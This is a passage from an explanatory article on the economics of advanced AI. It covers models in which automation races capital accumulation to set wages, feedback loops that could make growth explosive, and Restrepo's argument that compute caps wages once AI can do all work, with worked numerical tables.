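a year. Here 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year once machines do nearly everything, 0.04 is the rate at which people discount the future, and 0.1 is the share of capital that wears out each year. Dividing by 2 reflects people's reluctance to consume much less now in return for more later. The 18 percent is therefore largely a consequence of assuming very productive machines. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same formula would give 8 percent.

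With an elasticity of 0.5, the model implies these long-run rates of wage growth:

| Yearly decline in the share of tasks only people can do | Yearly wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | None, after wages fall to the return on capital |

When the rate of automation is at most 9 percent a year, capital is plentiful and faster automation puts it to better use, so wages grow at twice that rate. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital runs short, and wages grow at twice the difference between 18 percent and the rate of automation. Above 18 percent, investment never catches up with automation.

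Wages can rise while the labor share falls. At 15 percent a year, wages grow by 6 percent but output grows by 18, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Korinek and Suh write that the labor share approaches one in this range, but this appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the growth rates they give in the same proposition.

### Is there a limit to the complexity of human work?

The race never ends if machines always leave some work for people. In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Korinek (2023) describes two views on whether they will. The first is an extrapolation from experience since the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over simple tasks and people moved to more complex ones. On this view, the complexity of tasks has no upper limit, so people can keep moving to more complex ones.

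The alternative view treats the brain as a computing device that turns sights and sounds into movements, thoughts and emotions. On this view, even creativity and intuition come from the interactions of the brain's circuits. Biology limits how much the brain can compute, and its slow senses and language limit how quickly it can exchange information. If so, there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and a machine that keeps improving will reach that limit.

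Wages can rise forever only if task complexity is unlimited and complex tasks are numerous enough that automation doesn't outrun investment. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually do every task, and the wage then equals the return on capital no matter how much people have saved.

An extreme case shows how sudden the change could be. Suppose that people in Korinek and Suh's model invest until capital earns only 14 percent a year, the lowest return at which they would keep their savings intact. The wage would be about 1.5 when machines do 61 percent of tasks, 14 at 90 percent and more than 1,100 at 99 percent, but only 0.5 at 100 percent. No real economy would follow this path closely, since reaching 99 percent would take almost 9,000 units of capital per unit of labor. Still, the example means that rapidly rising wages would be weak evidence that labor was safe.

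### Four simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths of automation from the same starting point, where machines do 60.8 percent of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor. These values give workers 66 percent of income. The threshold starts at 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people falls by 1% a year and never reaches zero | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with capital income |
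| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Growth takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over most tasks, but an endless tail remains | Grows throughout | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

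In the two AGI scenarios, the wage falls from about 1.4, the initial level implied by the starting values, to 0.5. Workers lose almost two thirds of their pay, and nothing in the model makes the wage grow again. In the fourth scenario, so many tasks become automatable at once that there is too little capital to go with the workers. The wage recovers because, after some years, investment has added enough machines to make labor scarce again.

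The starting point affects wages in the first few years. With capital fixed at 4.6 units, the wage would be highest at about 58 percent automation, so the simulated economy begins slightly past the peak. Without new investment, further automation would reduce wages immediately. Autor and Kausik instead place the United States before the peak, and determining which side it is on would require better measurement of the inputs.

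Korinek's article for the IMF covered the first three scenarios and gave each a more than 10 percent chance of happening, though he said he was highly uncertain. Those probabilities could leave up to 70 percent for other outcomes, so he was arguing for preparing for each scenario, not forecasting that one of them would come true. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, keeps each scenario above 10 percent and changes the timing of the fast one from five years to between three and five.

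In the aggressive scenario, counted from December 2023, wages would collapse around the end of 2026. Nothing like that has happened across the economy, which is evidence against the exact schedule but not against a similar collapse that starts a few years later.

The simulations describe a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital, and its income from capital more than makes up for its lost wages. Most real households own little capital, so the wage collapse would be a disaster for them unless governments shared out the gains. Korinek argues that this should be possible, because replacing workers with machines raises output even as it lowers wages. He recommends that governments test their tax systems and safety nets against each scenario, and perhaps introduce a small basic income that they could increase if wages fell.

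### What could raise or lower wages further

The main model leaves out several things that could change the result, including the fixed supply of land, minerals and sunlight. Korinek and Suh add such a factor to the business-as-usual scenario and give it 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after about 25, although there are still tasks that only people can do. Each new machine has less land and fewer minerals to work with, so its return falls until investment stops. Automation continues and eventually outpaces capital accumulation. This extension holds technology constant, which makes it a pessimistic case.

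If machines also do research, technology improves faster. In a version of the model without fixed factors, a worker always produces at least $A$, so a rising $A$ lifts wages even after a collapse. Automated research can also make growth accelerate sharply. Korinek and Suh think that automated research and scarce natural resources will probably both matter, but they do not combine them in one model, so the long-run level of wages after full automation is an open question even within their framework.

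Society might also prefer to leave some jobs to people even after machines can do them, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs," and in their model, enough of them would keep labor scarce and wages growing. They question whether the preference would last, though. If AI judges were clearly less biased than human ones, it might become hard to defend letting humans decide people's cases.

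Korinek's policy paper lists further reasons why human work might persist. Some are temporary. Firms need time to build and install machines, much practical knowledge is unwritten, customers may distrust AI, and the law requires people in certain roles. He expects doctors and lawyers to spend some years passing on an AI's advice to clients who want to hear it from a person. Other reasons may last longer. People may want a therapist who can truly share their pain, enjoy watching human athletes, prefer human work for religious reasons, or need to judge whether AI behaves as they want. But he expects demand for human services to decline even in these areas, because AI services will keep improving and choosing a person will mean giving up more.

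A government could also slow automation to keep wages growing. The table of long-run rates implies that wages grow fastest when the share of tasks left to people falls by 9 percent a year. Korinek and Suh apply this to the scenario with AGI in 20 years, where a government that cares only about wages lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it. Wages then keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything it could have produced with full automation. Since the model's one household owns all the machines, it would be better off without the policy. The argument for slowing automation therefore depends on ownership being unequal and on governments being unable or unwilling to redistribute.

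Automation would affect workers at different times, depending on their skill. In the version of the model where workers differ in skill, each person can do tasks only up to some level of complexity, and once machines pass that level, the person's wage falls to the return on capital. More skilled workers can keep earning more. If skill has no upper limit, a shrinking group at the top may see its income rise without bound while nearly everyone else's wage equals the return on capital. If there is a limit, the top group eventually loses its advantage too. Workers who have invested heavily in education lose more when their wages fall this way than those who have not.

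The timing also depends on how easily capital can move between tasks. The main model assumes that firms can use any machine for any automated task, but in reality a warehouse cannot do the work of a computer chip. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, people will keep doing them until firms have built enough computing power. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall while the new computing power is replacing workers and rise again once the replacement is complete. Owners of computing power earn unusually high returns until the supply catches up. Changes in wages should therefore lag behind changes in what AI can do, and the length of the lag depends partly on how fast firms can build data centers.

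### New tasks and the assumed path of automation

Many economists expect people to find new work as machines take over existing work. ITIF's *Getting Korea's Narrative Right* (2025) makes this case against a related model by Pascual Restrepo. The think tank considers full automation a theoretical extreme. It argues that adoption is slow and uneven, and that automation has never reduced the total number of jobs because tasks change and higher productivity creates new demand for labor.

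Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs, such as prompt engineering, mostly recombine tasks that machines may already have mastered. Their business-as-usual scenario already represents a world in which people never run out of work. Wages can also collapse without full automation, as they do for several years in the scenario with a bout of automation, so showing that some human tasks will remain does not rule out a collapse. Slow adoption is a better objection to the model, since it gives investment time to keep up.

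The reply about recombined tasks assumes that human abilities stay fixed. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the blogger lydianottingham raises the possibility of augmenting people to do more complex work, which Korinek and Suh do not explore. In the model, augmentation would raise the upper limit on complexity, but it would preserve labor's advantage only if that limit kept rising about as fast as machines improved.

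Some writers appeal instead to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both do better by trading than by not trading, even when one is better at everything. People would specialise in whatever machines were relatively worst at. Korinek agrees that such trade would continue but denies that it would protect wages, because the principle doesn't determine the price at which the two sides trade. Horses still have a comparative advantage over people in some kinds of work, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

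A more technical objection is that Korinek and Suh assume the path of automation rather than explain it. In their model, the automation frontier advances at a constant exponential rate regardless of wages, profits or investment. They justify the rate by Moore's law (the long-run doubling of computing efficiency about every two years) and similar trends. They also show that, whatever the distribution of tasks, wages must lie between two paths, one with no new investment and one with as much investment as savers would ever choose. But they still take the frontier's movement as given, and they leave innovation that responds to economic conditions for later work.

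Investment might itself speed up automation. Acemoglu's *Capital and Wages* (2025) starts from the standard result that more capital raises wages when technology is fixed, then lets technology respond. When capital is abundant, inventors have more reason to develop ways of using it in place of labor, and if this response is strong enough, wages fall. In his growth model, wages still rise in the long run, but a higher saving rate lowers them at first and can also slow their later growth. Investment is workers' main protection against a wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's race, so a strong response of this kind would weaken that protection.

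In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as the economy accumulates data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, the economy shifts toward those that generate little data, such as the ones people do, and wages stagnate in the long run. Wages also stagnate in Restrepo's model, where capital accumulates but doesn't become more productive at individual tasks. But in Korinek and Suh's model, wages can grow forever even when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, if automation is slow enough. Wages therefore depend both on how easily tasks substitute for one another and on what makes machines better at new tasks.

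## Why some economists think growth could accelerate sharply

In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario for AGI, wages collapse, yet output eventually grows by 18 percent a year because people keep investing in machines. In a 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek trace such accelerations to two feedback loops. In the first, machines replace labor in production, so people can expand the workforce by investing output in more machines. In the second, machines also do research, so investing output in them produces ideas that raise output further.

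### Machines that build machines

The production loop is easiest to see when machines and people are perfect substitutes. Output is then

$$Y = AK + BL$$

where $L$ is a fixed number of workers, each producing $B$, and $K$ is the number of machines. $A$ is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. If people save a fraction $s$ of output and a fraction $d$ of the machines wears out each year, growth approaches $sA - d$.

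Suppose a machine can produce half a machine a year, people save 40 percent of output, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year. Growth settles at 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 10 percent a year. If $A$, the annual output per machine, doubles, growth rises to 30 percent. Growth is fast and exponential if $A$ is constant. If $A$ rises steadily, growth accelerates without limit, although output stays finite at every date. Labor's share of income falls to zero in both cases. These results don't require machines to be perfect substitutes for workers. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one is enough, provided that machines are productive enough for new ones to be built faster than old ones wear out.

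Trammell and Korinek show that with a steadily rising $A$, growth would keep accelerating under the usual assumptions about saving, even if people weakened the loop by saving less as they got richer. Interest rates would climb so high that even impatient people would keep investing. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people became ever less willing to trade consumption today for consumption later.

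The loop also works if machines can replace people only in building other machines. Suppose the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year, while consumer goods still need labor and follow the formula with exponents of one third for machines and two thirds for labor. Consumption then grows by 10 percent a year, and workers keep two thirds of the income from making consumer goods. This outcome requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly one in the consumer sector, because with a lower elasticity the limited supply of labor would hold consumption back.

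Natural resources slow the loop. If land and minerals earn a fixed share of income and technology grows at the rate $g_A$, output in the long run grows at

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A}{1-\bar{\alpha}}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the share earned by everything that investment can multiply. If machines did all the work and resources earned 5 percent of income, technology growth of 1 percent a year would support output growth of 20 percent, compared with 1.5 percent at a capital share of one third. Growth would be much faster than today, but it would no longer accelerate. The result is sensitive to the resource share, since a share of 10 percent would halve the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek put today's share below 5 percent, though it could rise once machines were plentiful and land was not.

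### Machines that do research

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues recall in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth theory gives conditions under which this process would speed up or fade. In a semi-endogenous model, technology grows at the rate

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

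where $L$ now stands for the number of researchers. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers. If machines take over research while production still needs people, research effort grows with the capital stock, which in turn grows with output. The equation becomes

$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

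With a constant population, growth now depends on how $\lambda/\beta$ compares with one. If it equals one, technology grows exponentially. If it is higher, each advance makes the next one come faster, and technology in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. If it is lower, growth fades unless the population rises.

Bloom and colleagues estimate that $\lambda/\beta$ is about one third for the US economy as a whole. At that value, automating research alone would not sustain growth, let alone make it explode. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run technology growth from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

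A large temporary burst of growth is still possible. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could then run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips had doubled about every ten months for six years. If a brain's work takes ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates, the number of virtual researchers falls to about 1 million.

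Machines might also be more productive researchers than people. A laboratory could run many copies of its best AI researcher, whereas expanding a human workforce usually means hiring less able people. The economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that without this decline in average ability, $\lambda/\beta$ would be about three fifths. A large AI system could also hold more ideas at once than a brain can, and its parts could communicate faster than people do.

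Estimates for chips and software are much higher. The efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as their research workforce, which would imply a ratio of 5. The efficiency of AI software has roughly doubled each year, halving the computation needed for a given ability, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which implies a ratio above 1. The true ratios are likely to be lower, because both estimates are based on the assumption that all the progress came from the industry's own researchers. Chips have probably benefited from discoveries elsewhere, and AI researchers have had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments.

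### When both loops run

Automation of production makes the research loop easier to sustain, because each new idea then leads to more investment. Let capital have exponent $\alpha$ in production and $\xi$ in research, with population fixed:

$$Y \propto AK^{\alpha}, \qquad g_A \propto A^{-\beta}K^{\xi}$$

Capital grows in line with output in the long run, so $K$ is proportional to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Substituting this into the research equation gives

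$$g_A \propto A^{\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha}-\beta}$$

Technology, capital and output grow exponentially if $\xi/(1-\alpha)$ equals $\beta$, and hyperbolically if it exceeds $\beta$. When machines do all the research, $\xi$ equals $\lambda$, so explosive (hyperbolic) growth requires $\lambda/\beta$ to exceed $1-\alpha$. The table applies this condition to the estimates above.

| Source of the estimate | $\lambda/\beta$ | Explosive if $\alpha$ is one third? | Explosive if $\alpha$ is 0.95? |
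|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | No | Yes |
| US economy, with researchers of constant ability | 0.6 | No, but close | Yes |
| AI software | Above 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Semiconductors | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The value 0.95 corresponds to full automation with resources earning 5 percent of income, and even a ratio of 0.06 would then be enough. The case for explosive growth is therefore much stronger if an economy has automated both production and research than if it has automated research alone. The last two rows describe single industries, so they apply to the whole economy only if progress in AI or chips can drive progress everywhere else.

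A numerical example shows how hyperbolic growth behaves. Let technology start at 1, grow by 2 percent a year at first, and follow

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 0.02\,A^{1.5}$$

The combined loop gives this result if, for example, $\beta$ is 1, $\xi$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is two thirds. The solution is $A = 1/(1-0.01t)^2$, and the growth rate is $0.02/(1-0.01t)$.

| Year | Level of technology | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
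| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% |
| 75 | 16 | 8% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite |

The growth rate doubles after 50 years, again after another 25, and again after another 12.5. At a steady 2 percent, technology would reach only 7.4 times its starting level after a century. The two paths would be hard to tell apart in growth measurements for the first few decades.

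No real economy would follow the equation to year 100, because infinite output would need infinite energy and materials. The equation would become inaccurate well before then, because resources would grow scarce as machines multiplied and would take a larger share of income, lowering $\alpha$ until the condition for acceleration failed. Useful ideas may also run out, factories take time to build, and adding researchers cannot speed up some experiments.

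Something similar may have happened before. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, better technology fed more people, who had more ideas, and this accounts for roughly hyperbolic population growth over much of the human past. This feedback loop broke when birth rates fell as countries grew rich. A future acceleration could also end for a reason the models leave out, but it could still transform the economy first.

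### The odds of explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu, writing as researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth, including the combined loop, and nine against it. They calculate that, with the US estimate of 0.32, growth accelerates if doubling all the inputs that people can accumulate multiplies output by at least $2^{0.68}$, or about 1.6. Full automation would meet that condition unless land or other fixed inputs mattered far more than they do today.

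Another argument leaves out research altogether. If technology stands still but people can invest in digital workers, output grows by more than 30 percent a year when

$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the cost of an AI system that does one person's work and $s$ is the saving rate. At 2023 hardware prices, and with $10^{15}$ operations a second for the brain, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000 per worker. The required saving rate is then about 20 percent, which is ordinary for a rich country. Depreciation of 30 percent a year would double it to 40 percent, a level that some East Asian countries have reached.

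However, if the brain's work takes ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The calculation also leaves out robots. Adding a $100,000 industrial robot to each digital worker would raise the required saving rate to about 83 percent. But the price of a given amount of computation had been halving about every two and a half years, so the argument is more persuasive for AI that arrives in the 2030s or 2040s than it was for the economy of 2023.

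The remaining argument allows for partial automation. If machines do all but a fraction $f$ of tasks at almost no cost, and workers move to the tasks that are left, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 10 percent of tasks left to people and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average more than 30 percent a year if this took less than about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range of elasticities from studies of capital and labor as a whole, though, and individual tasks may be harder to replace with one another. An elasticity of 0.2 would give only an 18-fold increase. Weak-link models, which expect slower growth, emphasise this kind of bottleneck.

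The increase is also an upper limit, because it assumes unlimited machine work on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so most of the gain would require more chips.

They rate each of the nine objections by how likely it is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance of preventing explosive growth |
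|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Countries would have to cooperate for decades against strong incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Use of land and energy could grow at least a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks to be automated add the most output | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control to be useful | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
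| Statistics miss the gains | Agencies' past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Digital workers could still multiply | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | The preference would have to cover much of the economy | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them made labor something investment could multiply | Very unlikely |
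| Physics limits output | The limits are still far away | Very unlikely |

The evidence behind some of these replies is thin. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu cite England, which banned exports of machinery during the Industrial Revolution but failed to stop smugglers from taking it abroad. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from other countries, but it is weaker evidence on whether governments could keep AI out of their own courts and hospitals, where enforcement is easier.

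On resources, they note that growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the beginnings of agriculture and has met one new bottleneck, the slowdown in population growth. From this they derive a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because land and energy use could still expand greatly. But output growing at 30 percent a year increases a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so if output needed land in proportion, even a hundredfold expansion in land use would allow only a short period of explosive growth.

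Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and they call any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. An earlier report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy gave 30 percent. Nine objections that are each unlikely to hold could still make explosive growth less likely than not. If five of them each had a 15 percent chance of holding and the other four a 5 percent chance, and all were independent, the chance that none held would be only 36 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are not independent, because if many capable AI systems working in parallel can get around one bottleneck, they can probably get around others.

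### Simulating the production loop

Two years later, Erdil, Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI built a simulation of the whole process, *GATE* (2025), which users can run with their own assumptions. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, computer hardware and research into better chips and software. The resulting computing power goes partly into training AI and partly into running it. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the rest of the computing power determines how many digital workers there are for each task. Output is

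$$Y = A\,T^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

where $T$ combines the tasks done by people and digital workers, $F$ is a fixed factor such as land, and $\alpha$ and $\mu$ are the shares of capital and the fixed factor. The tasks in $T$ have an elasticity of substitution below one, so those that AI cannot yet do are bottlenecks. Building chips or factories quickly costs extra.

Users of the model can set how much computing power full automation requires and how far that is above the level at which AI starts to affect the economy. If the gap is small, automation happens abruptly. Users can also choose whether workers displaced by AI move to other tasks immediately or never work again. Output grows faster when workers can move, because they relieve the remaining bottlenecks.

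With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Even when the planner doesn't know how much work AI will be able to do, it reinvests more than a fifth of output in AI each year, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*.

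Epoch AI interprets the gap between ideal and actual investment as a sign that the world may be investing far too little. The gap could equally mean that the model overstates the returns, since investors with their own money at stake chose to spend much less. The model's planner also counts benefits that no company could capture. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that the people who control research spending ignore its benefits and harms to others. He also called some of the cost assumptions controversial. An optional setting brings the model somewhat closer to a market by reducing the planner's incentive to do research.

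*GATE* also leaves out general research, which would speed growth up. It holds $A$ constant, so AI improves chips and software but does not discover better drugs, materials or ways to organise a firm. It mainly simulates the feedback loop in production. Models of this kind often predict that growth levels off after full automation, whereas a model with general research might show it still accelerating. The 23 percent figure is best read as the result of a thought experiment about ideal investment. Slow growth in 2027 would not refute the mechanism, because nobody has invested as much as the model's planner would.

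### Automating AI research first

AI companies plan to automate their own research before most other work, which raises the question of whether progress in one small sector could spread to the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and colleagues (2026) model innovation as a network in which advances in one field make research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI systems that do research. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic links together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

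A hypothetical example shows why the links matter. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further 0.5 percent improvement in software and 0.4 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to a further 0.5 percent in chips and 0.4 percent in software. If both improve by 1 percent, each improves by 0.9 percent in the next round and 0.81 percent in the one after, so progress fades. Now suppose that each time both fields improve by 1 percent, higher output also pays for research that improves each by another 0.2 percent. The next two rounds then bring improvements of 1.1 percent and 1.21 percent, and progress accelerates, which neither field could have sustained alone.

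Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as tasks are automated fast enough. The 5 percent assumption is modest, but full automation of software research is demanding because it includes the last and hardest parts of a researcher's job.

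The result also depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand or a billion of them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because research has to be divided into tasks whose results researchers can later combine. It still concludes that automated research would probably produce an explosion, but it questions the usual evidence, because past data come from human workforces that were tiny compared with the number of AI researchers companies might one day run.

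Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version in which progress has a maximum speed, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Automating research would then bring the economy closer to that speed but could not exceed it. The data cannot rule this out, since Bloom and colleagues estimated only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, and very low values of both would fit as well as high ones. Some other growth theories predict no acceleration because, if new inventions replaced old ones too quickly, an inventor would have too little time to earn back the cost of the research.

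### Signs in the data

If the production loop had begun, capital would be getting better at replacing labor, and computers would make up a rapidly growing share of investment. The economist William Nordhaus tested for these signs in 2021 and found that capital and labor were still complements and that growth was not rising. Trammell and Korinek report that updating the tests to 2025 does not change his conclusions, and the supply chains for robots and computers show little evidence that machines are driving their own production.

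These tests are less informative about the research loop. An explosion that began inside AI laboratories could leave GDP, wages and investment almost unchanged until shortly before it spread. Better evidence would come from the laboratories, such as data on how much of their research AI does and how much faster software improves as a result. Capital's share of the cost of AI research has been rising at an accelerating pace, as the loop would require. However, the same trend would appear if the field just needed more computing power.

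## Growth and wages when computing power is the scarce input

If AI can do every kind of work, wages depend on how much computing power exists and what else people could use it for. Restrepo (2025) studies this case in *We Won't Be Missed*, a chapter for the NBER's volume on transformative AI. In his model, output eventually grows as fast as the stock of compute, while a worker earns at most the value of the compute that could replace them. Labor's share of income falls toward zero, even though people may still have jobs and earn more than they would without AI. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

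### Work that growth needs and work it can do without

People or computers can do any task in the model. The amount of task $i$ that the economy completes is

$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{\alpha_i}$$

where $L_i$ is labor, $Q_i$ is compute, and $\alpha_i$ is the compute needed to match one unit of labor. Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge that makes $\alpha_i$ finite for every task. This includes physical work, for which he treats $Q$ as a bundle of computing power and energy. It also includes work such as therapy, where a high $\alpha_i$ stands for the extra computation that would make up for the missing human touch. Automation is then always possible, though it may cost too much to be worthwhile. Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit and that doubling all inputs doubles output.

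Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. If output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or its marginal value must also grow without limit. His examples include food and energy production, logistics and science. With supplementary work, output can grow without limit while both the amount of work and its marginal value stay bounded. Restrepo suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, judging and perhaps academic economics as examples. His July 2025 draft called supplementary work "accessory" work.

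Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck is broader than the usual one. In the constant-elasticity formula that most task-based models use, every task is a bottleneck by this definition, even if the elasticity of substitution is well above one. This is because the value of an extra unit of a task keeps rising when output grows and the amount of that task does not. Supplementary work therefore exists only if some tasks are easier to do without than the standard formula allows.

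Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, because society might prefer to use its compute for problems such as fusion energy or asteroid defense. Fortune (2026) overstated his claim, reporting that he expects most human work to escape automation.

### Why machines take over all bottleneck work

Restrepo's argument has four steps:

1. Once AGI exists, people could spread compute evenly over all tasks, and output would then grow at least in proportion to compute. The best use of compute must do at least as well, so output grows without limit.
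2. Suppose that only people do a certain bottleneck task. The workforce can supply only so much of it, so the value of one more unit must rise without limit.
3. Meanwhile, the value of compute in its other uses does not rise, because extra compute goes to uses that are no more valuable than the existing ones.
4. Eventually, moving some compute to the bottleneck task adds more output than it costs elsewhere, so machines start doing it.

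People can keep working on a bottleneck task, but they do it alongside machines. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although that principle might suggest that people and machines should each specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set their relative price, and only the small one specialises. Here compute corresponds to the large country and people to the small one.

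### Why wages stop following output

Once machines do some of every bottleneck task, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. People therefore do best in the task that would take machines the most compute. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ is the compute that could replace one of them in their most compute-intensive task, and $A$ is what an extra unit of compute adds to output. Competition sets the price of compute at $A$ and the wage at $A c_s$.

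A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and two tasks, accounting and nursing. Its output is the square root of the product of the amounts of accounting and nursing. Without AI, 50 people do each job, output is 50 and the wage is 0.5. With AGI, replacing an accountant takes 10 units of compute and replacing a nurse takes 40. Everyone works as a nurse, which saves 40 units of compute per person, so the workforce is equivalent to 4,000 units. With the best mix of tasks, each unit of compute produces 1/40 of a unit of output, so the wage is 1.

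| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 36,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 396,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Wages hold steady as the economy grows fiftyfold, but labor's share of income falls from 50% to 1% because all the extra income goes to the owners of computing power.

The cost of the compute that could replace workers also caps wages in supplementary work. If these workers earned more, firms would use compute instead. Firms leave this work to people because enough people want to do it to keep its wage low.

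The labor share might not fall quickly. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second. If each human brain performs $10^{16}$, eight billion people have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, computers would match human capacity in the early 2030s. If AGI existed by then, labor's share would be at most about half, and it would shrink quickly afterwards.

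### The wage ceiling in dollars

The highest hourly wage for a job is the compute needed to do an hour of it, multiplied by the rental price of compute. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second. Suppose that a chip performing $10^{15}$ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, a price chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The last column shows the highest wages if compute becomes scarcer and the price rises to $10.

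| Operations per second to do the job | Ceiling at $2 per chip-hour | Ceiling at $10 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | $2 an hour | $10 an hour |
| $10^{16}$ | $20 an hour | $100 an hour |
| $10^{18}$ | $2,000 an hour | $10,000 an hour |

Scarce compute raises the ceiling on wages because a chip that replaces a worker cannot do anything else at the same time. If other users would pay $10 an hour for that chip, employing a person instead frees chip time worth $10 an hour. A shortage of chips therefore protects wages, and this protection weakens as chips get cheaper.

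The range is too wide to show whether most of today's wages are above or below the ceiling. AI might also need much less computation than a brain. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate a researcher's working day at about 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that day would cost $5, compared with $160 for eight hours at $10^{16}$ operations a second. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current systems.

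### How the order of automation affects wages

Restrepo compares two paths to the long run. In the first, algorithms arrive early and compute is scarce. Firms automate the tasks that need the least compute first, and workers gradually move to the others. In the example, accounting is automated first, and the wage stays at 0.5 until the last accountant has become a nurse. It then climbs to 1, at which point using compute for nursing becomes worthwhile. With more tasks and skills, some wages can fall for a while as people leave a newly automated task, but total wages rise throughout.

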